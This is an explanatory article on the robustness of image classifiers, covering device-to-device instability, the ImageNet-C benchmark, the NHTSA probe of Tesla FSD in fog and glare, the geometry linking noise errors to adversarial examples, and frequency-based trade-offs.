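L₀(x) + α · Lₛ(x, x′)

L₀ is the usual loss. Lₛ is low when the network responds similarly to x and x′, and α sets its weight. The researchers tried two versions of Lₛ. Relative entropy compares the probabilities the network gives to the possible labels. Embedding distance compares the lists of numbers the network computes just before its final layer.

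They trained the network further on Samsung photographs and then measured instability between Samsung and iPhone photographs. The results of Cidon and colleagues were:

| Altered version x′ | Instability with embedding distance | Instability with relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary further training) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
| Samsung photograph with Gaussian noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| Samsung photograph with random changes to colour, contrast, brightness and JPEG quality | 5.12% | 4.52% |
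| One of ten iPhone photographs of the same class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| The matching iPhone photograph | 3.91% | 6.32% |

The best result, 3.91%, is 46% below the 7.22% from ordinary further training. The 75% reduction given in the paper's abstract is probably measured from the network before any further training. Ten photographs per class from the new phone worked almost as well as a full set. Software distortions did nearly as well without any photographs from the new phone, which matters because developers can't collect pictures from every phone. Stability training also raised accuracy slightly. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the researchers tuned the settings separately for each version.

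The second remedy was to give the network raw photographs from both phones, converted in the same way. This reduced instability by only 11.5% on average, which is surprisingly little if image processing causes most of the disagreement. Cidon and colleagues point out that a phone's "raw" file may already have gone through part of the ISP. It is also possible that lenses and sensors, which they did not study separately, matter more than their other experiments suggest. The remedy was also unavailable on three of the five phones, which could not save raw files.

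The third remedy was to count a prediction as correct if the right label was among the network's top three. Accuracy rose and instability fell, each by about 30%. This may suit a search tool that can show several results, but not a system that has to act on a single answer.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary differences between devices change predictions, but its percentages may not apply elsewhere. The phones photographed a screen instead of real objects, there were only five classes, and MobileNetV2 is far smaller than current multimodal models.

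### Imitating natural noise in software

Few researchers can photograph thousands of objects with many cameras in every kind of weather. Most apply artificial corruptions to existing pictures, and ImageNet-C made this a standard test. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation pictures, which are separate from its training pictures:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise, and impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels much as faulty bits would.
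- **Blur:** poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera that moves quickly towards an object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, and elastic changes that stretch or squeeze small regions.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of every picture. Some corruptions also vary at random within a level, so the fog, for example, differs from picture to picture. Training on these corruptions is discouraged, because the benchmark is meant to test how a network copes with new conditions.

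The main score compares a network with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (the network's error rates on c, summed over the five severities) ÷ (AlexNet's error rates on c, summed in the same way)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has an mCE of 76.7, with scores of 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted-glass blur. On clean pictures, its error rate is 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, so its relative advantage is considerably smaller on corrupted pictures.

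A related score, relative mCE, subtracts each network's clean error before the comparison, so it measures how much corruption raises the error. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress on this measure between AlexNet and the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted pictures mainly because they made fewer errors in general.

ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark, tests whether a network's answer stays the same under very small changes. It turns each picture into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of change. In one sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. In others it rotates, tilts, gets brighter or gradually disappears behind snow. With m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

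FP = (number of times the answer changes from one frame to the next) ÷ m(n − 1)

The frames in the noise sequences don't follow from one another, so each noisy frame is compared with the clean picture instead. Flip probability resembles the instability that Cidon and colleagues measured, but it doesn't depend on whether any answer is correct, so a network that gives the same wrong label throughout a sequence has a flip probability of zero.

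### What the benchmarks leave out

The mCE gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, regardless of how often they occur in practice. Because it divides by AlexNet's error, an additional mistake also counts for more on corruptions that AlexNet handled well, whether or not those corruptions are common. Drenkow and colleagues suggest estimating how often corruptions occur from image metadata or measurements of picture quality. A hospital and a carmaker would then get different weights, and probably different rankings of the same networks.

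The benchmark also imitates conditions only roughly. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but an ordinary photograph doesn't record distances. The fog in ImageNet-C is instead a random cloud pattern from an algorithm also used to generate artificial landscapes. ImageNet-C adds sensor noise to finished photographs, whereas real sensor noise is present before the camera's demosaicing, noise reduction and compression, which all alter it.

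Finally, each picture has only one intended corruption, although real conditions often combine several. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight, unintended compression artefacts.

Ford and colleagues found that this light compression can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. They had trained Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, on pictures with Gaussian noise. When they added the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise in memory and fed the images directly to the network, its accuracy was 57%. On the released JPEG files with the same type and severity of noise, its accuracy was 10%. The network labeled one noisy picture of a space shuttle "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence after it, although people would struggle to see a difference between the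 two versions.

Compression harmed a network without noise training much less than the noise-trained network. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, accuracy without noise training fell from 40.3% on images kept in memory to 36.6% on the JPEG files, while accuracy with noise training fell from 67.5% to 40.3%. Compression therefore reduced the benefit of noise training from 27.2 percentage points to 3.7.

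The noise-trained network handled compression alone better than the ordinary network, scoring 63.6% against 56.2% on the benchmark's JPEG corruption, applied in memory. It also coped well with noise alone, but badly with noise and compression together. A likely reason is that it had learned to ignore noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, and JPEG leaves a different pattern. Ford and colleagues blame the compression artefacts but don't test this explanation. Their result also means that scores from the two versions of ImageNet-C are not comparable.

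### Whether synthetic gains carry over

Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on ImageNet-C to indicate greater robustness in general, because its corruptions are numerous and varied. The JPEG result gives reason to doubt this, since compression can remove most of the gain from noise training even when the pictures contain the same kind of noise. Cameras process and usually compress every picture, so a gain on synthetic noise alone is weak evidence that a model will do better on camera pictures.

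The phone experiment was more encouraging. Cidon and colleagues' software distortions reduced disagreement between predictions on photographs from two phones, from 7.22% to 5.12% with embedding distance and from 6.62% to 4.52% with relative entropy. Plain Gaussian noise helped almost as much, although it looks nothing like the difference between an iPhone and a Samsung. With relative entropy, both reduced disagreement more than real iPhone photographs did. Synthetic changes can therefore make predictions more consistent under real changes, at least when the real ones are small.

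A network design that ranks high on one robustness test may rank much lower on another. Tang and colleagues trained different designs with matched settings and tested them on ImageNet-C, on real differences in decoding and resizing, and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers found difficult. ResNeXt-101 ranked first on ImageNet-C, second on ImageNet-A and fourth on decoding and resizing. EfficientNet-B4 ranked first on decoding and resizing but wasn't in the top five on ImageNet-C. Only two designs were in the top five on all three tests.

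ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-152 were also among the five most accurate designs on clean pictures, so they may just be better networks overall. Drenkow and colleagues describe a measure called effective robustness that separates robustness from this general quality. It is a model's accuracy on changed pictures minus the accuracy expected from its score on clean ones, based on the results of many other models. A second measure, relative robustness, is the accuracy on changed pictures after an intervention, such as a new training method, minus the accuracy before it. To show that synthetic training carries over to real photographs, a method should improve both measures on them, rather than just lower mCE.

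### Fog, glare and Tesla's driver assistance

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether natural noise caused a failure, because a system's other parts and its users also affect the outcome. In October 2024, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in reduced visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but needs constant supervision. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

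Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The investigation is mainly about this software, which allegedly fails to recognise when fog or glare has degraded the cameras' view and to alert the driver appropriately.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis. By then it had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it had reviewed, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead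 or never detected it.

Tesla began to update the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it told the regulator about a fatal crash in November 2023. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed by then. Tesla also said that gaps in its data kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and includes six more recent incidents that may be related.

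The crashes did occur, and NHTSA found late or missing warnings in those it reviewed. The claim that they amount to a safety defect is still an allegation, and the agency says only that the data "raise concerns" about both the original and the updated software. The nine crashes also do not show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, since that comparison would require the number of miles driven in fog.

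The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode and the distances at which the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and why a 2024 update changed a visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA asks whether Tesla intends to file a recall for any of its software changes.

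Other questions concern a feature Tesla calls direct photon counting, which the company said in April 2025 eliminated the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, much like the raw photographs in the phone experiment. NHTSA has requested the test results and a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature.

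## How errors in random noise imply nearby adversarial examples

Gaussian noise only roughly imitates what a camera does to a picture in poor light, but it is convenient for theory. For a simple enough classifier, the share of noisy pictures it gets wrong determines exactly how close the nearest adversarial example is. Ford and colleagues built on this to argue that research on natural noise and research on attacks are largely about the same errors.

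### The formula for a flat boundary

A decision boundary is the surface where a classifier's label changes. For a linear classifier with two labels, the boundary is flat, like a plane in three dimensions. The error set for a correctly classified picture x₀ is then everything on the other side of the boundary from x₀, a region called a half-space.

Let d be the distance from x₀ to the boundary, and let w be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. Noise δ moves the picture towards the boundary by w·δ, the part of δ that lies along w. The rest of the movement runs parallel to the boundary and changes nothing. If the noise in every value is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then w·δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ too, however many values the picture has. The distance follows in three steps:

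1. The classifier errs when w·δ is greater than d.
2. This happens with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.
3. Solving for the distance gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and is negative for error rates below one half.

Suppose that a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of a picture when σ is 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away from the original picture. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of values in the picture. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and the typical length is 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is more than 20 times as far from the original as the nearest error is. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of only about 0.17. The formula for d doesn't contain n. More dimensions make the noise longer,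 but nearly all of the added length runs parallel to the boundary.

The distance also changes little with the error rate. Reducing the rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles d, to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate must still fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5 away. A linear model can therefore make almost no errors in noise and still have errors close enough for an attacker to reach easily.

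Real classifiers have more than two labels, so several boundaries can surround a picture. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) replaces the network near each picture with a linear approximation, then uses a normal distribution in several variables to compute the probability that noise pushes the picture across none of them. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to sparse noise, to the rounding of pixel values, and to Gaussian noise that is correlated between pixels. With correlated noise, the σ in the formula has to be the standard deviation of the movement towards the boundary, which can be much larger or smaller than the standard deviation of the noise in any single pixel.

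### Random directions and the square root of the dimension

Researchers had noticed a few years earlier that classifiers tolerate larger random changes than worst-case ones. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) analyzed this gap for linear classifiers. In its example with 2,500 input values, the classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change.

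Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, generalised this to networks. They pick a random direction and measure how far a picture has to move along it, forwards or backwards, before the answer changes. In n dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√n towards the boundary, so the picture has to move about √n times the shortest distance to the boundary. That is about 55 times for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 times for ImageNet. The ratio in the worked example was smaller, about 24, because that noise crossed the boundary only 1% of the time, whereas √n describes how far a picture typically has to move in a random direction to cross it.

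Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can change only m of the n dimensions, selected at random, but may choose the best change within them. This change must be about √(n/m) times the shortest distance. An attacker with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as one with all of them, which can still be hard to see in a large picture. To demonstrate this, they built a change entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It was invisible in the picture and made the network classify it as "Pineapple".

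A network's boundary can bend, so the rule needs a limit on curvature. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at the point where it bends most sharply. Their theorem requires the curvature times the shortest distance to the boundary to be at most roughly 0.2·m/n, which is extremely strict for a single random direction (m = 1) in a large picture (large n).

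In tests on 1,000 pictures for each of four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the rule's prediction, even when the attacker could use only 1% of the dimensions. The tests didn't go below 1%. The curvature of the boundaries was too hard to estimate, so the researchers looked at two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where two of them met. The evidence is therefore strong for attackers who can use a small share of the dimensions, and less direct for purely random noise.

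### Measurements on networks

For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the σ of random noise at which the network erred on 1% of noisy copies. For a linear model, the nearest error would then be 2.33σ from the picture. They searched for the nearest error with PGD. They did this for three CIFAR-10 networks (one with ordinary training, one with noise augmentation and one with adversarial training) and two ImageNet networks without adversarial training. Most results fell close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

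One CIFAR-10 picture illustrates why the prediction works. With σ = 0.05, the network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies, each typically 2.8 away from the original. Averaging a large number of these misclassified copies cancels the random movements and keeps their shared movement towards the boundary. The averaged picture was only 0.33 from the original, and the network still misclassified it. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12, and the formula predicts one at 0.11.

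The panda photograph fits the formula less well. From its errors in noise, the formula predicts an error at a distance of about 0.25. The search for one particular wrong label found an error fairly close to that distance, at 0.189, but the search for any wrong label found one at only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would have caused errors in about 38% of the noisy copies instead of 0.1%. The boundary there must therefore bend away from the photograph, so noise almost never reaches it and the errors in noise don't reveal how close it is.

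The distances found with PGD are also only upper limits, so the results support only the claim that adversarial examples are at least about as close as they would be for a linear model with the same error rate on noisy inputs. Ford and colleagues conclude that a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain why typical adversarial examples are so close.

### A theorem about noisy pictures

The linear formula also appears in a theorem that holds for every classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell. The inequality is related to an older result about area. Of all plane shapes with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter, so it gains the least area when a thin band is added around it. Similarly, of all sets with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when a band is added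 around it.

Let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of x₀ falls in the error set E, and let ε be any distance. Then

P[a noisy copy lies within ε of E] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So if μ is below one half, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same distance as in the linear case, where the error set is a half-space. Any other error set with the same error rate brings errors at least as close to the typical noisy picture.

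With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error, and 99% must be within 0.47. No training method or network design can avoid this without lowering the error rate in noise.

To see how close networks come to this limit, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and ran PGD from every copy. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was already close to the theorem's maximum. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moved errors farther from noisy pictures, but mainly by reducing the error rate in noise. Moving them farther still therefore requires fewer noise errors, which are hard to eliminate. Even for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test pictures had a noise error rate of at least one in a thousand. For each of those pictures, half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.31 of an error.

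### The gap between noisy and clean pictures

Adversarial examples usually start from clean pictures, which the theorem doesn't cover. The noisy copies of a clean picture are centred on it, but almost none land close to it, and the theorem doesn't rule out the clean picture being far from every error.

For example, an artificial classifier could be right about everything within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 picture and wrong about everything beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 nearly always has a length close to 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate is 1%, as before. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from the nearest error, in line with the theorem, but the clean picture is 5.71 from the nearest error instead of 0.23.

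No known network behaves like this, but this has been shown only by measurement. The inference from noisy pictures to clean ones depends on boundaries being nearly flat, which Fawzi et al. and Ford et al. observed but did not prove.

Other theorems try to cover clean pictures directly by using the concentration of measure, the tendency of probability in many dimensions to gather close to any reasonably large set. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) explains that the concentration of a data distribution limits how robust any imperfect model can be to adversarial attack. If clean pictures were spread smoothly over the space of all possible pictures, nearly every one would have an error close by.

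Real pictures don't seem to be spread like that. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the space a class of pictures occupies by fitting a box around many altered copies of its photographs. The volume shrank as e^(−λn), and λ grew with resolution. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. With values like these, one of the best-known theorems gives a negative lower bound on the probability of a nearby error, so it guarantees nothing.

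The same researchers then attacked 192 networks trained at four resolutions. Attacks got easier as resolution rose, as measured by the mean squared change per value. One of their classifiers used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web. Fooling it on 90% of the seed photographs took a mean squared change of 1.74 millionths at 64 by 64 pixels and 0.17 millionths at 400 by 400. But the larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so the l2 length of the change rose from about 0.15 to 0.29. The flat-boundary formula suggests a similar pattern, because the distance it gives doesn't depend on n and is spread over more pixels as resolution rises.

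### How flat the boundaries are

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the shape of the decision boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each picture, they searched for the nearest error, then for the nearest error in a direction at right angles to all the previous ones, and repeated this for up to 50 directions. The distance to the error grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. With an ordinarily trained network, even the change needed in the fiftieth direction was hard to see.

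Flat boundaries alone can't produce this many perpendicular directions that lead to errors. Once a search has used the direction that points straight at a flat boundary, every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each picture, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine such directions, and the rest have to come from curved boundaries.

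Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary was notably more curved within the directions their attack had identified than within randomly chosen ones. Noise moves a picture almost entirely in directions unrelated to an attack, so the boundary it meets may be flat enough for the formula to work. The results also count against Szegedy and colleagues' early idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets.

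Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, yet in the measurements by Ford and colleagues, the adversarially trained network was farthest from the linear prediction. This may be because the flattening is strongest close to the training pictures, as Paiton and colleagues found, while noise moves pictures much farther out.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the number of dimensions each class fills. They started from random noise and altered it until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a given class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real pictures of one class vary in only 10 to 20. If every class fills nearly the whole space, every picture is close to every class. Across 18 networks,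 those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust to attack.

This explanation overlaps with the flat-boundary account, since a half-space also extends in every dimension. But it doesn't explain why attacks succeed at such small distances. In the simplified model that Salvatore and colleagues use, a region that fills all the dimensions is still about 7 away from a random point, while attacks succeed at distances of less than 1.

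### Passing a test with noise

The formula lets a researcher infer nearby adversarial examples from noise errors. It is much less useful in the other direction, when a noise test finds no errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a picture at distance ε from a flat boundary and draw noise evenly from a ball of radius r around it. The probability of an error is at most

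½ · (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, with noise up to ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change, the chance that a noisy copy is misclassified is about one in ten million. A tester who tried a few thousand noisy copies would almost certainly find no errors.

Sutton and colleagues rely on the same geometry as Ford and colleagues, though their conclusions sound opposite. Ford and colleagues hold the noise per pixel constant, so the length of the noise grows with √n and it keeps reaching the boundary. In Sutton and colleagues' analysis, the length is fixed and the noise per pixel shrinks as n grows. Errors in noise are evidence that adversarial examples are near, but the absence of such errors is weak evidence of safety unless the noise is heavy and the sample very large.

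In their experiments, a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test pictures in typical two-class problems from CIFAR-10. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each picture for which the attack succeeded. Random changes up to five times as large as the attack's change caused at least one error on 2.6% of these pictures, and changes up to ten times as large did so on 41%. On ImageNet, changes up to ten times as large caused errors on only 2.5% of pictures with one network and 1.4% with another.

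The measurements agree with the theorem that random noise must be far longer than an adversarial perturbation to cause an error. But 41% is far above the theorem's limit of about 0.02% for 2,000 draws, which holds if the boundary is flat and the attack found its nearest point. Either the attack often missed the nearest error, or many of the boundaries bend towards the picture.

The effect also depends on a margin between the classes. Random noise fails to reveal a classifier's weakness when that margin is small but definite. Sutton and colleagues analyse a case in which two classes touch, so typical pictures lie closer to the boundary as n grows, and random noise keeps causing errors in any number of dimensions.

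*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a related result for linear regression on Gaussian data. Requiring a model to withstand most random perturbations lowers its ordinary performance, but this loss disappears as the dimension grows, while the loss from requiring it to withstand every perturbation does not. In this setting at least, a model can become robust to noise with almost no loss in ordinary performance and remain vulnerable to attack.

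### Why a small safe radius doesn't guarantee accuracy in noise

A classifier that withstands every attack within some radius is guaranteed to withstand random noise only within that same radius, and typical noise is much larger than the radii researchers test. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier makes no errors within an l2 distance of 0.5 of an image. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image a distance of about 5.5, eleven times as far, so the noisy image is practically never inside the safe region.

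The l-infinity norm has the same problem. A common radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes about three quarters of an image's 3,072 values by more than that, so the chance that all of them stay within the radius is effectively zero. This is true whether the radius comes from a failed attack or from a proof.

If the boundary is flat, a safe radius of 0.5 implies an error rate below one in three million at this noise level. Without that assumption, the radius puts no limit on the error rate under noise, because the classifier could be wrong about every picture just outside it.

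The adversarially trained MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues comes uncomfortably close to this. It withstands most attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.3, yet Ford and colleagues found that it handles most kinds of noise worse than an ordinary network does:

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
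| Pepper noise at a rate of 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise limited to the 100 main directions in which digits vary | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is a shortcut that suits MNIST. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can learn to apply a threshold that turns dark greys black and light greys white. This removes any change too small to cross the threshold, but it doesn't reduce larger changes, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 raises about one black pixel in six by more than 0.3. A threshold is also highly nonlinear, so there is no reason to expect the formula to hold.

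Ford and colleagues propose checking new defences by measuring their error in noise, which takes little compute. Several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken also failed to improve accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this check would have exposed them. Failing the check suggests that a defence is weak but doesn't prove it, since the MNIST network fails even though it is robust within the tested radius.

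### Ordinary mistakes and adversarial ones

In their paper's title, Ford and colleagues call adversarial examples a consequence of "test error in noise". The words "in noise" matter because adversarial errors are quite unlike the errors a good network makes on clean pictures, as Kindermans and Staats (2022) found in *When adversarial examples are excusable*.

The researchers needed a task with unlimited data and labels known to be correct, so they wrote a program that draws curves on a 60-by-60-pixel grid. The network has to decide whether a curve crosses itself, and the program can compute the right answer. Each drawing comes from a list of numbers, the latent code, and small changes to the code produce slightly different curves. The researchers can estimate how close a drawing is to a borderline case by altering its code until the true answer changes.

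After training on 66 million drawings, the network was right 98.75% of the time. Of the drawings it got wrong, 53% were within the smallest distance tested of the true dividing line, compared with 6% of all drawings. People would often struggle with these drawings too, because the crossing is hard to spot.

Changing the pixels by an l2 distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The errors appeared almost everywhere, on easy drawings as well as borderline ones. When the attacker could change only the latent code, which always produced a properly drawn curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Kindermans and Staats conclude that nearly all the pixel attacks had worked by creating pictures that the program cannot draw, about which the network had learned nothing.

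High accuracy on clean pictures therefore gave no protection, even with almost perfect data. Training the network on drawings with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.08) raised its accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on borderline drawings. This fits the link between noise and attacks well. With a flat boundary, keeping errors more than 0.15 away from a drawing requires the network to misclassify less than about 3% of that drawing's noisy copies at this noise level, which is achievable when training data is unlimited.

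The protection was weaker on larger pictures. At 120 by 120 pixels, a noise-trained network was 96.50% accurate against an attack of length 0.15. With four times as many pixels, an attack must be twice as long to change each pixel by the same amount, and at length 0.30 accuracy was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the volume around the clean pictures grows exponentially and the network needs more and more data to learn what belongs there.

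## Why the same training helps against noise and hurts against fog

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise or on attacks made CIFAR-10 networks more accurate on noisy pictures but less accurate in fog and at low contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues traced much of this trade-off to spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness or colour varies across a picture.

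### Fine detail and broad shading

Any digital picture is a sum of striped wave patterns that differ in direction, stripe width, position and strength. Wide stripes have a low spatial frequency and form broad shading, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and form fine detail, such as fur and sharp edges. Across a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, the widest stripes complete one cycle and the narrowest complete 16. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern, and these strengths make up the picture's spectrum. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

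Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 picture X from its corrupted version C(X) and averaged the spectrum of the difference over many pictures. The disturbances fell into different parts of the spectrum:

- **Noise.** Gaussian noise has the same average energy at every frequency. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so noise drowns out fine detail long before it hides the shading. The nine lowest of the 1,024 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 spectrum receive less than 1% of the noise.
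- **Blur.** Many kinds of blur remove or alter fine detail and leave the shading alone.
- **Fog and low contrast.** Fog adds a smooth haze. Lowering the contrast moves every value towards the average, so the difference is a faint negative of the picture itself and, like the picture, has most of its energy at low frequencies.

The trade-off may occur because noise makes fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy pictures learns to depend more on shading. It then performs better when something disturbs the detail, but worse when fog changes the shading.

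### Adding one pattern at a time

To test this idea, Yin and colleagues measured how sensitive a network is to each frequency:

1. Take a single wave pattern U, scaled to an l2 norm of 1.
2. Add it to a test picture as X + r·v·U, where v is a fixed norm and r is randomly 1 or −1.
3. Do the same to many pictures and record the network's error rate.
4. Repeat for the other frequencies and plot the error rates as colours on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

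The result is a Fourier heat map. The norm of the change, v, was fixed at 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet, so differences between points on a map come from the frequency of the change and not from its size.

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. Noise augmentation had similar effects on ImageNet.

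A second test used random noise from a limited band of frequencies, always with a norm of 8. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but it did far worse than they did when the noise contained only high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues also trained networks behind a filter, without any added noise. A low-pass filter removes fine detail before the picture reaches the network, and a high-pass filter removes the broadest shading. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severities for each corruption, were:

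| Pictures | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 54% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 89% | 65% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 78% |

The low-pass filter alone reproduced the trade-off, helping against noise and blur but hurting against fog and contrast. It helped much less against shot noise than noise augmentation did, so training on noise must do more than make a network discard detail.

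On ImageNet, a high-pass filter raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and at low contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered accuracy in Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. This is probably the best evidence for the explanation, because a simple change to the input shifted accuracy as predicted.

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that a network's sensitivity to each frequency depended on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. They measured sensitivity by applying the Fourier transform to the gradient of the loss, which shows how strongly each frequency affects the loss. The link between sensitivity and errors also appears in language models that accept pictures. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), noise of a fixed size reduced accuracy most at the frequencies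 to which a model was most sensitive.

### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on noise with fog's spectrum should prepare a network for fog. Yin and colleagues made such noise by adding up all the wave patterns with random strengths:

fog noise = the sum over all frequencies (i, j) of N(0, σᵢⱼ²) · Uᵢⱼ

Here N(0, σᵢⱼ²) is a random Gaussian number, and σᵢⱼ matches the typical strength of fog at that frequency. Training on this noise reduced the network's accuracy in fog at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. Yet the network's heat map had improved at low frequencies, so it had become more robust to low-frequency noise but not to fog.

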